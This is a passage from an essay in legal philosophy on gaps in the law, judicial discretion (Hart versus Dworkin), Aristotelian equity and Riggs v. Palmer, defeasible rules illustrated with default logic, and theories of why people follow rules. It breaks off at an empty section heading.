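Raz agreed with Kelsen that the law's silence creates no gap, but thought that law could have gaps for other reasons. His essay "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps" (1979) is the subject of Navarro's *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (2024). Raz held that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted. These facts may not settle whether a vague word covers a borderline case, or which of two conflicting reasons prevails. A judge then has discretion. For Raz, there could be a gap if Carla had heard a rumour, because "good faith" is vague, but not in case 5, where no rule applies. His gaps are therefore almost the reverse of those in Alchourrón and Bulygin's table.

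The argument about silence depends on conclusive legal reasons, meaning reasons that settle what a person legally must do. Write LRp for "the law gives Carla a conclusive reason to return the land", and L~Rp for "according to the law, Carla has no conclusive reason to return the land". The law would be silent if neither were true:

~LRp and ~L~Rp

Raz claims that L~Rp is true whenever LRp is false, and the other way round. If the law gives Carla no conclusive reason to return the land, then according to the law she has none. We can therefore replace ~L~Rp with LRp, and the description of silence becomes:

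~LRp and LRp

This is a contradiction, so the law cannot be silent. Raz concluded that when no law supports the claimant, the dispute "should be settled in favour of the other party", so Ana would lose.

Navarro objects that Raz rules out legal silence by definition. If "the law does not require it" and "according to the law, it is not required" mean the same thing, the equivalence holds, but it only restates that there either is or is not a conclusive reason, and nobody can work out from that who gets the land. Navarro adds that if judges have a duty to dismiss claims that no law supports, this duty must come from a social source, not from the meaning of "permitted".

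This second objection is especially awkward for Raz, who himself insisted that law comes from social sources. Many legal systems probably have a practice of dismissing such claims. In those systems, Raz's conclusion about Ana would be correct because judges follow that practice. A system without it could still have gaps.

Raz also considered cases with no conclusive reason for or against an act. He said that the reasons cancel each other out, so the person may act or not, and the law has no gap. Navarro finds no argument for treating every such case this way. Lawmakers may have weighed Ana's interest against Carla's and found them equal, or they may never have thought about them. Only in the first case have they decided that Carla may do as she likes.

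Raz also thought that judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to morality, which would make gaps much more common. Endicott, in *Raz on Gaps*, finds this surprising, because English law can refuse to enforce immoral contracts, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. A law that appeals to morality does not seem to leave every case open, since a judge asked whether a contract to sell a bicycle is immoral would have nothing to decide.

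### Rules that ignore a feature

Kelsen's description of gaps as answers people dislike fits some cases better than case 5. Suppose Carla received the land as a gift, honestly believed it was Bruno's to give, and spent twenty years building a farm on it. Under the code, she must return the land because she paid nothing, but none of the rules takes the farm into account. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an axiological gap: the rules provide a solution but leave out a feature that ought to make a difference.

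They separate this from ordinary disagreement with a law. Someone may think that every honest recipient of a gift should keep the land. The code already distinguishes gifts from sales and honest recipients from dishonest ones, so this critic can object to its answer but cannot complain that it leaves out a relevant distinction.

Rodríguez describes a German case of 1927 that shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of gap. A doctor had performed an abortion to save a woman who had become suicidal because of her pregnancy. The criminal code punished abortion, with no exception for such cases. The court said the code had a gap, filled it by extending a provision on necessity, and acquitted the doctor. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that the provision covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative, so the code did have an answer, which was to punish the doctor. The court had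 rejected that answer because it ignored the danger to the patient.

What we call this affects how we describe what judges do, though it may not matter to the doctor. In case 5 a judge has no rule to apply, while the German court had one and declined to follow it. Rodríguez warns that lawyers who say the lawmakers would have made an exception often express their own values, since it is hard to prove what the lawmakers would have done. He accepts, though, that some are honestly trying to reconstruct the lawmakers' values.

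Chiassoni points out that repairing an axiological gap takes two steps. If a law punishes all assisted suicide, and judges read it as punishing only non-therapeutic assistance, therapeutic assistance no longer falls under any rule, so they need a second rule saying that it goes unpunished. A judge who narrows a rule therefore briefly creates a gap like case 5, which a closure rule may fill.

### Hart's discretion and Dworkin's right answer

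Hart thought that the law may have no answer in a case like Carla's. In the *Postscript* to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994 after his death, he wrote that every legal system will have some cases in which the law dictates no decision either way. A judge who cannot refuse such a case or send it to the legislature has to make law to decide it.

In Hart's account, a judge who makes law has much less freedom than a legislature. He can make law only for the dispute in court, so he cannot introduce a new code or a large reform, and existing law limits his choices in other ways. He must have general reasons for his decision and must choose as a conscientious legislator would, according to his own beliefs and values. Hart accepted that another judge who met the same conditions might decide differently.

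Dworkin replied that this picture of the law is incomplete. He argued that the law includes statutes, decided cases, and the principles that best fit and best morally justify them. Courts do appeal to unwritten principles, as the New York court did in *Riggs v. Palmer* when it refused to let a murderer inherit. If such principles are already part of the law, a judge can look for the answer in them and never has to make new law. Hart reports that Dworkin thought every meaningful question of law had a single right answer, apart from some trivial exceptions.

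Carla's case shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this idea. One principle that might justify the code is that the law should protect honest buyers who have paid. It fits all seven decided cases, because Carla keeps the land only in case 1 and must return it whenever she was dishonest or paid nothing. She would keep the land in case 5 under this principle.

Another possible principle is that owners should not lose their land through anyone's dishonesty, or to someone who paid nothing. It also fits all seven cases, but in case 5 it requires Carla to return the land, because Bruno was dishonest. We therefore cannot tell from the seven decided cases which principle to apply to the eighth.

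Dworkin would look beyond the seven cases and ask how the rest of the law treats people who buy stolen goods or rely on forged documents, which might favour one of the principles. If both still fitted, he would ask which provides the better moral justification. Many people would say that Carla is innocent and has already lost her money, but Ana is innocent too and did not choose to deal with Bruno. Dworkin thought a question could have a right answer even if not everybody could agree on it or prove it. Persistent disagreement therefore does not refute his view, but the view still requires that one justification is better.

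In the *Postscript*, Hart accepted much of this description of how judges work. He wrote that when the explicit law does not settle a case, judges still look for principles with some footing in existing law and reason by analogy. He argued that this delays the judge's choice but does not always avoid it, because different principles can support different analogies. The choice would disappear only if existing law contained a unique set of higher principles that ranked the others for every such case, and Hart did not think it always did.

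Dworkin also pointed out that even in hard cases, lawyers and judges talk as if they were discovering an answer rather than inventing one. Hart replied that this is partly the ritual language of courts. When judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo in the United States, or Lord Reid in England, reflected on their work outside particular cases, they acknowledged that they sometimes made law. This weakens Dworkin's evidence, although judges can be wrong about what they are doing both when they decide cases and when they reflect on their work.

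Dworkin's other objections were moral. He thought it undemocratic for unelected judges to make law, and unfair to apply a new law to people who had already acted. Hart replied that democracies already let the executive make subordinate laws, and that a legislature can usually repeal a judge's rule it dislikes. He admitted that this control is weaker in the United States, where reversing a constitutional decision may require an amendment. He also argued that retrospective law is unfair when it disappoints justified expectations based on settled law, and that a hard case has no settled law on which to base such expectations.

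The reply about fairness is only partly convincing. Carla could not have relied on a rule about case 5, since there was none, but she could still reasonably complain that she had no way to find out whether her purchase was safe. Dworkin's theory would not have helped her much at the time either. If the right answer depends on a moral argument that experienced judges dispute, we can hardly expect a buyer at the notary's office to know it.

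The two positions also came closer over time. In another draft of the opening to his discussion of discretion, which his editors preserved, Hart wrote that Dworkin's later work had come very close to accepting that courts make law. He credited Raz with noticing this first. Dworkin's judge must decide which justification is morally best, and Hart's judge which result is best once the law no longer settles the matter. Both might read the same cases and rely on the same convictions, but they would still disagree about whether the losing party had been legally in the wrong all along.

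Dworkin's argument shows that the law often contains more than the wording of its rules, so a judge should not declare a gap as soon as the statutes give no answer. But it does not establish that looking further always leads to one result, and Carla's case gives some reason to doubt that it does, since lawmakers can enact seven sensible answers without choosing between two sensible reasons for them.

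### Whether a duty to decide proves there was an answer

Some legal systems forbid judges to say that the law has no answer. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 prevents judges from announcing general rules, so the duty to decide cases does not give them the power to legislate.

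The Swiss Civil Code of 1907 gives judges more explicit instructions. Under article 1, they apply the statute to every question that its wording or interpretation covers. If the statute has no provision, they apply customary law, and if there is no custom either, they decide by the rule they would make as legislators. They must also follow established legal scholarship and case law. A Swiss judge faced with case 5 would have to frame a rule that he or she was willing to apply to every honest buyer who pays a dishonest seller, and could not favour Carla just because she seemed more sympathetic.

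These duties do not prove that the law is complete. One could argue that they do, because judges must decide according to law and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so there must always be a law for them to find. But the Swiss article sets out what a judge must do when neither statute nor custom answers a question, and the French drafters also expected such questions.

The Swiss legal order provides a procedure for every case, because it authorises a judge to settle whatever existing rules leave open. Kelsen's followers might reply that it therefore provides for every case, but Ana and Carla have no answer about the land until the judge makes a rule. Hart's account describes this situation well. Established law gives judges the power to make new law and limits how they use it, so they can have a legal duty to decide a case even when existing law doesn't supply the decision.

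A *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") is a ruling that the law gives no answer. The best-known modern example is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Court found that international law neither specifically authorised nuclear weapons nor comprehensively banned them as such, and that using them would generally violate the rules of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president broke the tie with his casting vote.

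The Court could have tried to settle the question with a closure rule, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Lawyers often read this rule in the *Lotus* case (1927), where the Court's predecessor said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. The rule might have made the use of nuclear weapons lawful in the extreme case. The Court did not draw that conclusion, which suggests that at least half of its judges did not regard the rule as a truth of logic.

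The kind of gap the Court had found is less clear. It referred both to the state of international law and to the facts available to it, so part of the problem may have been a gap of knowledge. The humanitarian rules and the right of self-defence also seemed to conflict in the way Raz recognised. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented, objected that the Court had in effect declared a *non liquet* when it should have resolved the question. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the Court's restraint, partly because it was giving advice and did not have to settle a dispute.

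A court can be mistaken when it finds no answer, so the opinion does not prove that there was none. Suppose two states had brought the same question as a dispute, and the Court had been obliged to name a winner under the same treaties and customs. Dworkin might say that the judges would have looked harder and found the better argument. If so, the law already had an answer, and the duty to decide would only have made the judges look for it.

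## Correcting a rule in a case its makers did not foresee

A rule can give a clear answer that is wrong. A sign banning vehicles from a park covers an ambulance as plainly as a family car. A warden who lets the ambulance in is therefore departing from the words of the rule rather than filling a gap in it, and he needs a justification. The best-known one comes from Aristotle.

### Aristotle on equity

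Aristotle begins *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, by noting that people praise both equity (*epieikeia*) and justice, though if the two differ, it seems that one of them cannot be good. He resolves this puzzle by arguing that equity is a kind of justice. It is better than what is just according to the law, because it corrects the law, but it is not better than justice as such.

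He then explains that laws need correcting because they are all general, and on some matters nobody can say anything that is both general and correct. A lawmaker who must legislate on such a matter lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it does not hold in all. When an exception comes up, it is right to correct the omission by deciding as the lawmaker would if he were present, and as he would have provided in the law if he had thought of the case.

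Aristotle says the defect lies in the subject-matter, human action, and not in the law or the lawmaker. Hart's lawmakers run into trouble because they do not know what will happen, whereas Aristotle's lawmaker may know that his rule will sometimes fail and still be right to enact it, since no general rule on the subject would always succeed. A judge can therefore correct the rule without believing that anyone could have drafted a better one.

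*The Application of Universal Laws to Particular Cases* (Zahnd, 1996) retells an example from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. A law punishes anyone who wounds another person with an iron instrument. The lawmaker does not list the sizes and kinds of instrument, because the list would never end. Then a man wearing a ring hits someone. He is guilty under the written law, but Aristotle thinks he is not guilty in reality, presumably because a ring is not the sort of dangerous object the law was meant to cover.

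Aristotle also mentions a measuring rule that builders on Lesbos made of lead so that it would bend to the outline of each stone. He uses it to illustrate decrees, which deal with particular occasions where no law is possible, but later writers also apply the image to equity. Zahnd compares equity to a modern tape measure, which bends around an object but still has standard units marked on it. This is probably the better image, because a strip of lead that takes the shape of any stone cannot show that a stone is the wrong shape. Likewise, a judge who adapted the law completely to every case would never find that anybody had broken it. Something has to stay fixed, such as the aim of preventing serious injuries in the law about iron.

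Zahnd reports that most commentators describe Aristotelian equity as a way to fill gaps. Shiner (1994) disagrees in *Aristotle's Theory of Equity*, arguing that a law such as "Stealing is forbidden" mentions no exceptions but is right only for the most part. Someone who fights a fire at home with a neighbour's garden hose, taken without permission, is an exception, even though the law covers what he did. Any gap here is what Alchourrón and Bulygin call axiological, meaning that the law gives an answer but an unsatisfactory one. If equity only filled gaps, legislatures could make it unnecessary by passing more laws, but if laws hold only for the most part, each new law will probably bring its own exceptions.

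### The lawmaker's intention or natural justice

Scholars disagree about what a judge should consult when correcting a law. Magoja (2022), in *La justicia natural y la lealtad al legislador*, describes two views. Brunschwig holds that the judge should consider only what the legislator would have said, while Gauthier and Jolif think the judge measures the written law against a higher, natural law.

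Aristotle states the legislator test but never expressly says that an equitable judge relies on natural justice. In the *Rhetoric*, however, he tells litigants to appeal to a common law and to equity, as more just, when the written law does not favour them. He adds that the judges' oath to use their best judgment means they need not rely on written laws alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aristotle is explaining how to win a case and would give different advice to a litigant with the written law on his side.

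Magoja proposes a compromise in which natural justice consists of the city's basic moral and political values, on which its lawmakers based their laws. On this view, a judge who asks what the lawmaker would have said will arrive at those values anyway.

The tests give different results when the lawmaker was unjust. Suppose a tyrant enacted the law about iron because he enjoyed punishing people, and would have wanted it to cover rings. The judge would convict the man with the ring under the legislator test but acquit him under natural justice. Under Magoja's compromise, the judge would rely on the city's values, which helps only if they are better than the tyrant's.

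English lawyers blended the two tests. Bacon's Abridgment, an old digest of English law, advised judges to imagine asking the lawmaker whether he had meant to include the case, and then to answer as he would have if he were "an upright and reasonable man". A judge who adds this condition is no longer asking what the people who passed the statute would have said. Judge Earl repeated the advice in his majority opinion in *Riggs v. Palmer*.

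### *Riggs v. Palmer*

In August 1880 Francis Palmer, a widowed farmer in northern New York, made a will. He left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and the rest to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him, on condition that the estate support Elmer's mother. If Elmer outlived Francis but died under age, unmarried and childless, the daughters would inherit the property. Francis remarried in March 1882 and had shown some intention of changing his will. Elmer was sixteen and knew what he stood to inherit. That April, Francis drank from a bottle of rum containing strychnine and died.

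A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The usual penalty was life in prison, but the court sent him to a reformatory, which paroled him in 1886 (Meyer 2024, *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*).

The daughters sued to keep Elmer from taking the estate. New York's statutes set out how people could make, alter and revoke wills, and no clause expressly barred a murderer from inheriting from the victim. A referee and then a panel of three judges decided for Elmer. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887) the panel said that the case might prompt lawmakers to impose such a bar, but since they had not done so, "we cannot declare it". In 1889 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed this decision five to two.

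Earl admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, but he offered two reasons not to read them that way. One, for which he quoted Aristotle, was that the lawmakers had not foreseen such a case. The statutes existed so that people could leave their property to those they wished to benefit, and Earl had no doubt that if the lawmakers had thought of a beneficiary who killed the testator to make the will take effect, they would have provided for the case. He cited a statute of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. He also cited Blackstone, who thought that if Parliament gave a man power to try all cases on his manor, he still could not try his own.

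Earl's other reason, which did not depend on what the lawmakers would have said, was that common-law maxims limit the effect of all statutes and contracts. One of these maxims is that nobody may acquire property by their own crime. Three years earlier, the United States Supreme Court had held that someone who insured another man's life and then murdered him could not collect the insurance.

The two reasons are hard to reconcile. The first assumes that the legislature never thought about heirs who murder the person they inherit from. But Earl also wrote that New York's lawmakers were familiar with the civil law, which barred such heirs from inheriting, and that they evidently thought the common-law maxims made a statute unnecessary. If they did think about the question, the case was not unforeseen, and their silence could equally mean that they had decided against a bar.

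Judge Gray dissented, in an opinion that the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* quotes at length. He argued that the legislature had set out exactly when and how people could change or revoke a will, and had left no room for equity. He said the majority was in effect writing a new will for Francis, possibly in favour of people he would not have chosen, and adding to the punishment that the criminal law had already fixed for Elmer. Earl thought the court took nothing from Elmer and only refused to let him gain property by murder.

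Gray's worry about Francis's wishes seems weak, because the will named the daughters as next in line, though only if Elmer died young. His argument about the legislature is better, because when lawmakers specify each way of revoking a will, it is reasonable to think they meant the list to be complete.

Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, made the case central to legal philosophy by using it against Hart's account of law. He argued that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, whereas principles can be outweighed. *Dworkin on rules and principles*, a summary for students, gives the example of a rule that a will is invalid unless three witnesses have signed it. If only two have signed, the will is invalid, whatever the other considerations. Since Dworkin counted principles as part of the law, he could say that Earl was applying the law when he refused Elmer the farm, and the case supported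 his right-answer thesis.

The history of *Riggs* makes the case less useful to Dworkin than it first appears. Meyer argues that the judges bent the law because they could not bear to see Elmer, free after about four years, enjoy the property he had killed for. Meyer's argument rests on circumstantial evidence, since the majority opinion does not mention the light sentence. But Meyer also reports that for thirty years most American state courts rejected *Riggs*, as did leading legal scholars. Dworkin could reply that these courts were mistaken about the law, but it is still hard to treat the case as proof that lawyers of the time felt bound by the principle.

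In 1896 the Court of Appeals found a way to use its equity powers in such cases. Meyer thinks this was better than letting a murderer inherit or distorting a statute. Roughly, a court with these powers can accept that a statute gives someone a right but forbid that person to benefit from it.

### Fuller's attack and Hart's reply

Earl and Gray agreed on what the statutes' words covered. In his 1958 attack on Hart, Fuller questioned whether anyone can know what words cover without knowing what they are for. Two of his examples were the war-memorial truck and the railway station.

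Fuller also asked readers to consider an unfinished sentence, "All improvements must be promptly reported to". We think of patients if it ends with "the head nurse" and of buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". He concluded that "improvement" has no core meaning that stays the same in every context, and that we work out what it means by asking what problem the rule is supposed to solve.

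Fuller then asked whether a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he freed the passenger who dozed off in the station and fined the man with the blanket who was still awake. He suggested that "sleep" in this statute might mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor for the night. Freeing the passenger is easier to defend than fining the other man, because it narrows the statute, as Aristotle would narrow the law about iron. The fine extends a criminal statute to someone who had not done what its words forbid, and the French drafters had good reasons for refusing judges that power.

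Hart had already answered this in the article Fuller was attacking, where he argued that plain cases remain. He thought courts should consider social aims when a case is doubtful, but that there can be borderline cases only if the rule clearly settles others. If courts could reconsider every case in the light of policy, rules would not control their decisions at all.

The unfinished sentence does not refute this, because it shows only that a word's meaning may depend on the rest of its sentence, and the sentence on the park sign is complete. The truck is harder for Hart to explain, but he can treat it as Aristotle treats the ring, by saying that the rule covers it and that someone must decide whether to make an exception. Fuller's better point is that officials who make such decisions need to know the rule's purpose even when its words are clear.

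Hart also warned against assuming that a decision guided by purpose is a moral one. A Nazi court could choose its sentences intelligently to terrorise the public. A judge in that system who asked what the lawmaker would have wanted might make a bad statute worse.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

Hart held that a rule can have exceptions its makers could not list and still be a rule. He called such rules defeasible, a term he borrowed from property law. For example, an agreement that meets certain conditions is a binding contract unless there is an exception, such as one party having been deceived or having acted under duress. To understand contracts, a student needs to learn about such exceptions as well as the conditions.

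In *The Concept of Law* Hart applied the same idea to promises. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, but on the day, going would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. You are excused from going, and nobody could list every such excuse in advance. Hart concluded that this does not mean you were never bound to go, because a rule that ends with "unless" is still a rule.

If the council wrote "No vehicles, except where there is good reason," the rule would allow for the ambulance and every other justified exception, including those nobody has thought of, but it would give drivers too little guidance. The family in the car has a heavy picnic basket, which is a reason to drive to the tables, and the council was supposed to decide whether such reasons are good enough. Drivers who must weigh everything for and against entering the park could do so without a sign. According to Shiner,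 Schauer calls a rule transparent if people discard it whenever following it would not serve its justification, and decisions under such a rule are the same as decisions made from the justification alone.

To guide action, a defeasible rule has to be enough for someone who knows only that a car is at the gate to decide what to do. It also has to rule out ordinary convenience as an exception, even if the council cannot say exactly what does count as one.

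### A small example in default logic

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, shows how one can withdraw a conclusion without changing the rule behind it. A default has three parts: something known, something that must be consistent with what is known, and a conclusion. The park rule could be:

Vehicle(x) : not Exempt(x) / Excluded(x)

If x is a vehicle, and it is consistent with everything known that x is not exempt, we conclude that x is excluded. Suppose the warden also accepts a second rule, which has no exceptions:

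AmbulanceOnCall(x) → Exempt(x)

The warden sees headlights in the fog and knows only that some vehicle, v, is approaching. Nothing he knows implies that v is exempt, so he concludes Excluded(v). Then he sees that v is an ambulance on call. The second rule now implies Exempt(v), which is inconsistent with "not Exempt(v)", so the default no longer applies. He has to give up the conclusion that v is excluded, although neither rule has changed.

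In ordinary deductive logic, new information cannot undo a valid conclusion. If a rule excludes every vehicle and v is a vehicle, then v is excluded, whatever else we learn about v. The council that made the rule would have to rewrite it to exclude every vehicle except ambulances on call, and rewrite it again for fire engines. If the rule is instead a default, which applies unless there is an exception, the council can leave it alone and add a separate statement that fire engines on call are exempt.

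Someone had to judge that ambulances on call are exempt, and someone would have to make the same judgment about the memorial truck, because the logic does not supply exceptions. Withdrawing "excluded" also does not establish that the ambulance is permitted to enter. The council needs another rule for that, such as a closure rule.

Defaults can also conflict, as we can see by writing *Riggs* in the same way:

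NamedInValidWill(x) : Inherits(x) / Inherits(x)

WouldProfitFromOwnCrime(x) : not Inherits(x) / not Inherits(x)

Elmer satisfies the first condition of both defaults. If we start with the first default, we conclude that he inherits, which blocks the second. If we start with the second, we conclude that he does not inherit, which blocks the first. Each result is consistent, and the logic does not determine which default has priority, so we need a further judgment. Earl gave priority to the principle about crime, while Gray thought that the legislature had left courts no power to apply it to wills.

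### The Chancellor's foot

The English lawyer John Selden thought that judgments of this kind made law depend on who was judging. In England the Chancellor, a high royal official, could give relief, known as equity, where the strict rules of the ordinary courts caused hardship. In a passage that Zahnd quotes, Selden complained that equity was as large or as small as the Chancellor's conscience. He compared this to using the Chancellor's own foot as the standard measure of a foot, when one Chancellor has a long foot and another a short one.

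*Riggs* partly supports the complaint. A referee, a panel of three and the seven judges of the Court of Appeals decided the case, and six of these eleven people thought Elmer should have the property. He lost because the other five were a majority of the highest court. The result could also depend on the state. Earl discussed a North Carolina decision that let a woman keep her widow's share of her husband's estate although she had been an accessory to his murder, and he refused to follow it.

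Judges can partly answer Selden by giving public reasons. A judge who acquits the man with the ring because a ring is not a dangerous weapon will find it hard to acquit someone who used an iron bar. According to Shiner, Dworkin distinguished weak discretion, in which an official has to use judgment but others can criticise the decision as a bad one, from strong discretion, in which no authoritative standards bind the official. Selden's objection applies most strongly to strong discretion, and a duty to give reasons pushes judges towards the weak kind. If Meyer is right, the published reasons in *Riggs* were not the real ones. But the published reasons could still constrain later judges, since the relatives of the next victim could cite them even if the murderer had served a long sentence.

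Precedent helps in the same way. Once a court has held that an ambulance may enter, the next driver can rely on the decision. Over time, as Shiner notes, English equity became a branch of law with ordinary legal rules. This makes equity more predictable, but the new rules are general too and will have exceptions. Precedent can also take a long time to produce agreement, as it did on whether heirs who murder can inherit from their victims.

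A third safeguard is a high threshold, so that judges depart from a rule only when its result is absurd or gravely unjust. Aristotle may have wanted such a threshold. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, cites a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle warns against changing laws lightly and recommends leaving some errors alone when correcting them would bring little benefit. Beever thinks this advice would be odd if judges could set a law aside whenever it led to injustice. He adds that Aristotle distinguished judges, who go by the law, from arbitrators, who go by equity. Where courts follow precedent, excusing one man with a ring makes a small change in the law, because the next man with a ring can claim the same exception. Where they don't, one could reply to Beever that excusing him does not change the law for anyone else.

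A threshold still requires judgment, because judges can disagree about what is absurd. But it leaves fewer cases to disagree about, since a strict Chancellor and a lenient one would probably both admit the ambulance. People for whom the rule works badly but not absurdly get no exception, such as a gardener who has to make ten trips with a wheelbarrow because he may not bring in his van.

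## How a rule guides people who cannot foresee its applications

The gardener is behaving a little oddly by leaving his van outside the park, since it would disturb nobody at seven in the morning and the council probably never thought about gardeners. If the rule were only a summary of what is usually best, he could ignore it whenever he knew better. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what else a rule does in someone's reasoning, which differ on how much a person must know before following it.

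### Reasons not to act on other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) analysed a rule as a reason to do what it requires, together with a reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. He called a reason not to act on another reason an exclusionary reason.

Without the rule, the gardener would weigh the convenience of driving his heavy tools to the flower beds against the noise and the damage to the grass. The rule gives him a new reason to leave the van outside, and it also excludes his convenience as a reason for driving in. He can still complain that the tools are heavy, but he may not use their weight as a reason to drive in.

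If the rule excludes reasons of convenience, it doesn't matter how many of them he has. The tools, the rain and a tight schedule might together outweigh the rule if it were only one more reason, even a weighty one.

A rule excludes only some competing reasons. The park rule presumably excludes convenience but not the need to save a life, so an ambulance driver may still weigh the emergency against the rule. On this account, a person has to know beforehand what the rule requires and roughly what kinds of reason it excludes, but not which particular reasons will arise. A council in 1958 could exclude the convenience of having a parcel flown to a park bench without knowing that anyone would want this.

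It can be hard to tell where the exclusion ends. A gardener with a bad knee cannot tell from the sign whether sparing the knee counts as convenience. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, praises the depth of Raz's account but has doubts about how far the exclusion reaches.

Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that good reasoning never needs exclusionary reasons, because one can resolve conflicts by weighing the values involved. If the gardener's reasons outweigh everything in favour of the rule, including the value of having a rule, it is hard to see why he should disregard them. If they do not, he can find that out by weighing them. This objection is strong for someone who weighs reasons accurately, but weaker for a gardener who tends to exaggerate his own inconvenience and may do better if he leaves it out of the weighing altogether.

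Raz also had a broader motive for keeping the idea. He called exclusionary reasons crucial to understanding promises, decisions, orders and authority, as well as rules (quoted in Heuer 2023, *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*). For example, someone who has decided to take the early train normally no longer acts on the attractions of the later one.

### Generalisations that stay in force

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts from the fact that rules generalise. A minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, bars some responsible younger people and admits some irresponsible older ones. An examiner who gave a licence to any careful fifteen-year-old would be treating the limit as transparent, looking through it to its purpose. Schauer calls a generalisation entrenched when people treat it as a reason for a decision even in cases where it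 fails its purpose, and he counts only entrenched generalisations as rules.

To follow an entrenched rule, a person needs to know what its words cover and whether the facts fit them. They need to consider the rule's purpose only if the words are unclear, as they are for the drone.

Entrenchment comes in degrees. Schauer thinks American law generally gives its rules presumptive force, which means officials follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. But an official might then have to examine every reason in every case to find out whether one is strong enough, and the rule would save no effort. Schauer tentatively answers that officials only need to take a "peek" at the other reasons, as when the warden doesn't look for reasons to admit vehicles but still notices a siren.

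The legal philosopher Gerald Postema objected that giving a rule presumptive force amounts to weighing everything in each case and counting the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer replied that the two differ in who controls the rule's weight. Someone who weighs everything may conclude that having the rule has no value in an empty park at dawn. If the rule has presumptive force, it keeps some weight even there, and the gardener needs a better argument than that the park is empty.

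### Plans with details to come

In *Legality* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro treats legal rules as plans, drawing on Michael Bratman's work on how people plan their own actions. A plan settles some matters and leaves others for later. Someone who plans in March to spend August in Lisbon can book a flight and turn down work for that month without knowing where she will eat. Choosing the restaurants in March would not improve the plan, since she will know more about them when she gets there.

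According to a review of the book on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, people can use plans to compensate in advance for failures of rationality or a lack of trust. They can also leave plans incomplete and fill them in as they learn more. On this account, a rule guides people partly by leaving details open. For example, the council can decide now to keep motor traffic off the paths and let the wardens set delivery hours once they have seen how many vans arrive.

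Those who follow the plan have to know which matters it settles and who may settle the rest. The details can stay open until someone has to act on them. The traveller loses nothing by choosing a restaurant at seven in the evening, but a drone operator who learns at her trial how the court has filled in the plan may lose a good deal. The traveller also fills in her own plan to suit her own aims, whereas the drone operator and the people sitting on the bench want different things from the park, so it matters who fills in the council's plan. Whoever fills it in must still apply it to the case, and a further plan cannot do that for them, as is true of any rule.

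*The Ineliminability of Hartian Social Rules* objects that Shapiro's theory obscures the fundamental role of customary practice in legal systems. For example, visitors may all keep to the right on a narrow path although nobody planned it. This objection is more serious for a theory of what law is than for an account of how written rules guide people, since a council that puts up a sign is planning.

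### The charge of rule worship

On all three accounts, people will sometimes keep to a rule when breaking it would have done more good. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, thought it was irrational to do this knowingly. He was writing about moral rules and assumed that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

Suppose following a rule has the best results in 99% of cases. Smart agreed that the rule would be useful to someone in a hurry, such as a man who sees a stranger drowning. It would also help someone whose judgment is biased, such as an unhappy husband who exaggerates his own misery and underestimates how much a divorce would hurt his children. But Smart thought it would be "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule when we have worked out the consequences, trust our calculation, and know that breaking it would be better this time.

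Smart imagined sailors with an almanac that gave their correct position 99% of the time and a long calculation that could give it every time. A sailor with no time for the calculation should use the almanac, but one who has done the calculation and got a different answer would be foolish to prefer the almanac. Smart allowed that a sailor who is likely enough to make mistakes in the calculation might still do better to trust the almanac.

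This exception may cover many of the cases in which people think a rule gives the wrong result. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a rule gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. An agent who may depart from it at discretion does so correctly in 40 of those 50 cases, but also does so wrongly in 10% of the other 950, or 95 cases. Including the 10 exceptions he misses, he makes 105 mistakes, while someone who always follows the rule makes 50.

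The agent is fairly good at this. He recognises four exceptions out of five and judges nine ordinary cases out of ten correctly. But ordinary cases are nineteen times as common as exceptions, so his false alarms outnumber the exceptions he catches. He departs from the rule 135 times and is right in only 40 of them, about 30%, so he is usually wrong when he thinks the rule gives the wrong answer. If the rule were as good as Smart's, with only 10 exceptions in 1,000 cases, the same agent would depart from it about 107 times and be right in 8.

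One answer to Smart is that people often follow a rule because they cannot reliably tell when it gives the wrong result, even if they feel sure. Smart could reply that he was asking about someone who knows, and the figures don't show why that person should keep to the rule. Schauer admits that faithful rule-following will produce some unjust or silly results. But he argues that judges decide many cases, and that it can be better to choose a procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand than one that leads to ten.

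This leaves a conflict between those who make rules and those who follow them. A council might want everyone to follow the rule because it expects drivers to make more mistaken exceptions than justified ones. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* points out that a rational person who regards a rule as a rough calculation must make their own assessment, which brings back the errors the rule was supposed to prevent. The council cannot easily admit only the drivers who know better, because those who wrongly think they know better will drive in too. A driver can avoid the conflict by allowing for their own fallibility, but Schauer notes that people may underestimate how often they are wrong. He therefore thinks it can be reasonable to give up in advance the power to make exceptions.

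### When to allow exceptions

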